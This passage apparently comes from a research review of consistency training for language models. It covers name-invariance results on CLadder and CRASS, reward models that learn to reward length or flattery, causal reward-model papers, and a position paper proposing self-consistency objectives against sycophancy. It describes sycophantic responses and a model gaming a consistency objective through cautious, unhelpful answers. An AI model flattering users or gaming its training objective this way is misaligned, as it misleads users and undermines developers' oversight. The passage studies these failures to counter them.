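Training for consistency under dropout widened the gap, because the network learns nothing about names from random changes inside it. Training on both versions without the consistency penalty closed most of the gap. This agrees with the theory of augmentation-only training, since each question appears equally often in both forms and the form is independent of the answer. On another benchmark, CRASS, training without the penalty reduced the gap more than the full method did, from 34.3 points to 18.2 rather than 23.4.

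The test had only 200 CLadder questions, and on larger samples the gap before training was not clearly different from zero. The remaining gap on CRASS may also be partly justified. If a question depends on everyday knowledge about the things it names, removing the names removes evidence, even though the correct answer stays the same.

### Reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses to match human preferences. If people tend to prefer long or flattering responses, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery itself. Consistency training could in principle address this by training the reward model to give the same score to pairs of responses that differ only in length or style.

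*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tests conditional and unconditional versions of a causal reward model on sycophancy, length, concept and discrimination biases. Its sycophancy test counts how often a fixed phrase of agreement appears in the responses, which is easy to measure but misses agreement phrased differently.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts. On mathematical problems, the model's average reward was almost the same for short and long responses, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. This comparison between groups does not show that lengthening a particular response would leave its score unchanged. A flat average is also not always desirable, since longer solutions may be correct more often.

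### Consistency as a general aim

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency in general. Ordinary training scores each response separately, but a sycophantic response may look reasonable until it is compared with the response to a user with a different opinion. They therefore propose objectives that score several responses together, and they expect that judging whether two responses are consistent will often be easier than writing the correct response.

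Their proposal includes relations other than equality. For example, if a model learns that a statement is true, it should classify any contradicting statement as false. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) aims more narrowly at the causal property of counterfactual invariance.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency objective by giving cautious, unhelpful answers, so they recommend combining the objective with ordinary training or limiting how far the model may drift. They also leave open when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. Gupta and colleagues' results give an example, in which requiring the same answer with and without a user's suggestion also removes the benefit of good suggestions. A better requirement would let the answer depend on how reliable the user is.

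One way to avoid the equality requirement is to reward correct answers directly. Gupta and colleagues describe work by Wang and co-authors (2026), who used reinforcement learning with cues that were correct half of the time and rewarded the right answer whether the cue was right or wrong. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right. Unlike consistency training, this approach requires knowing the correct answers.
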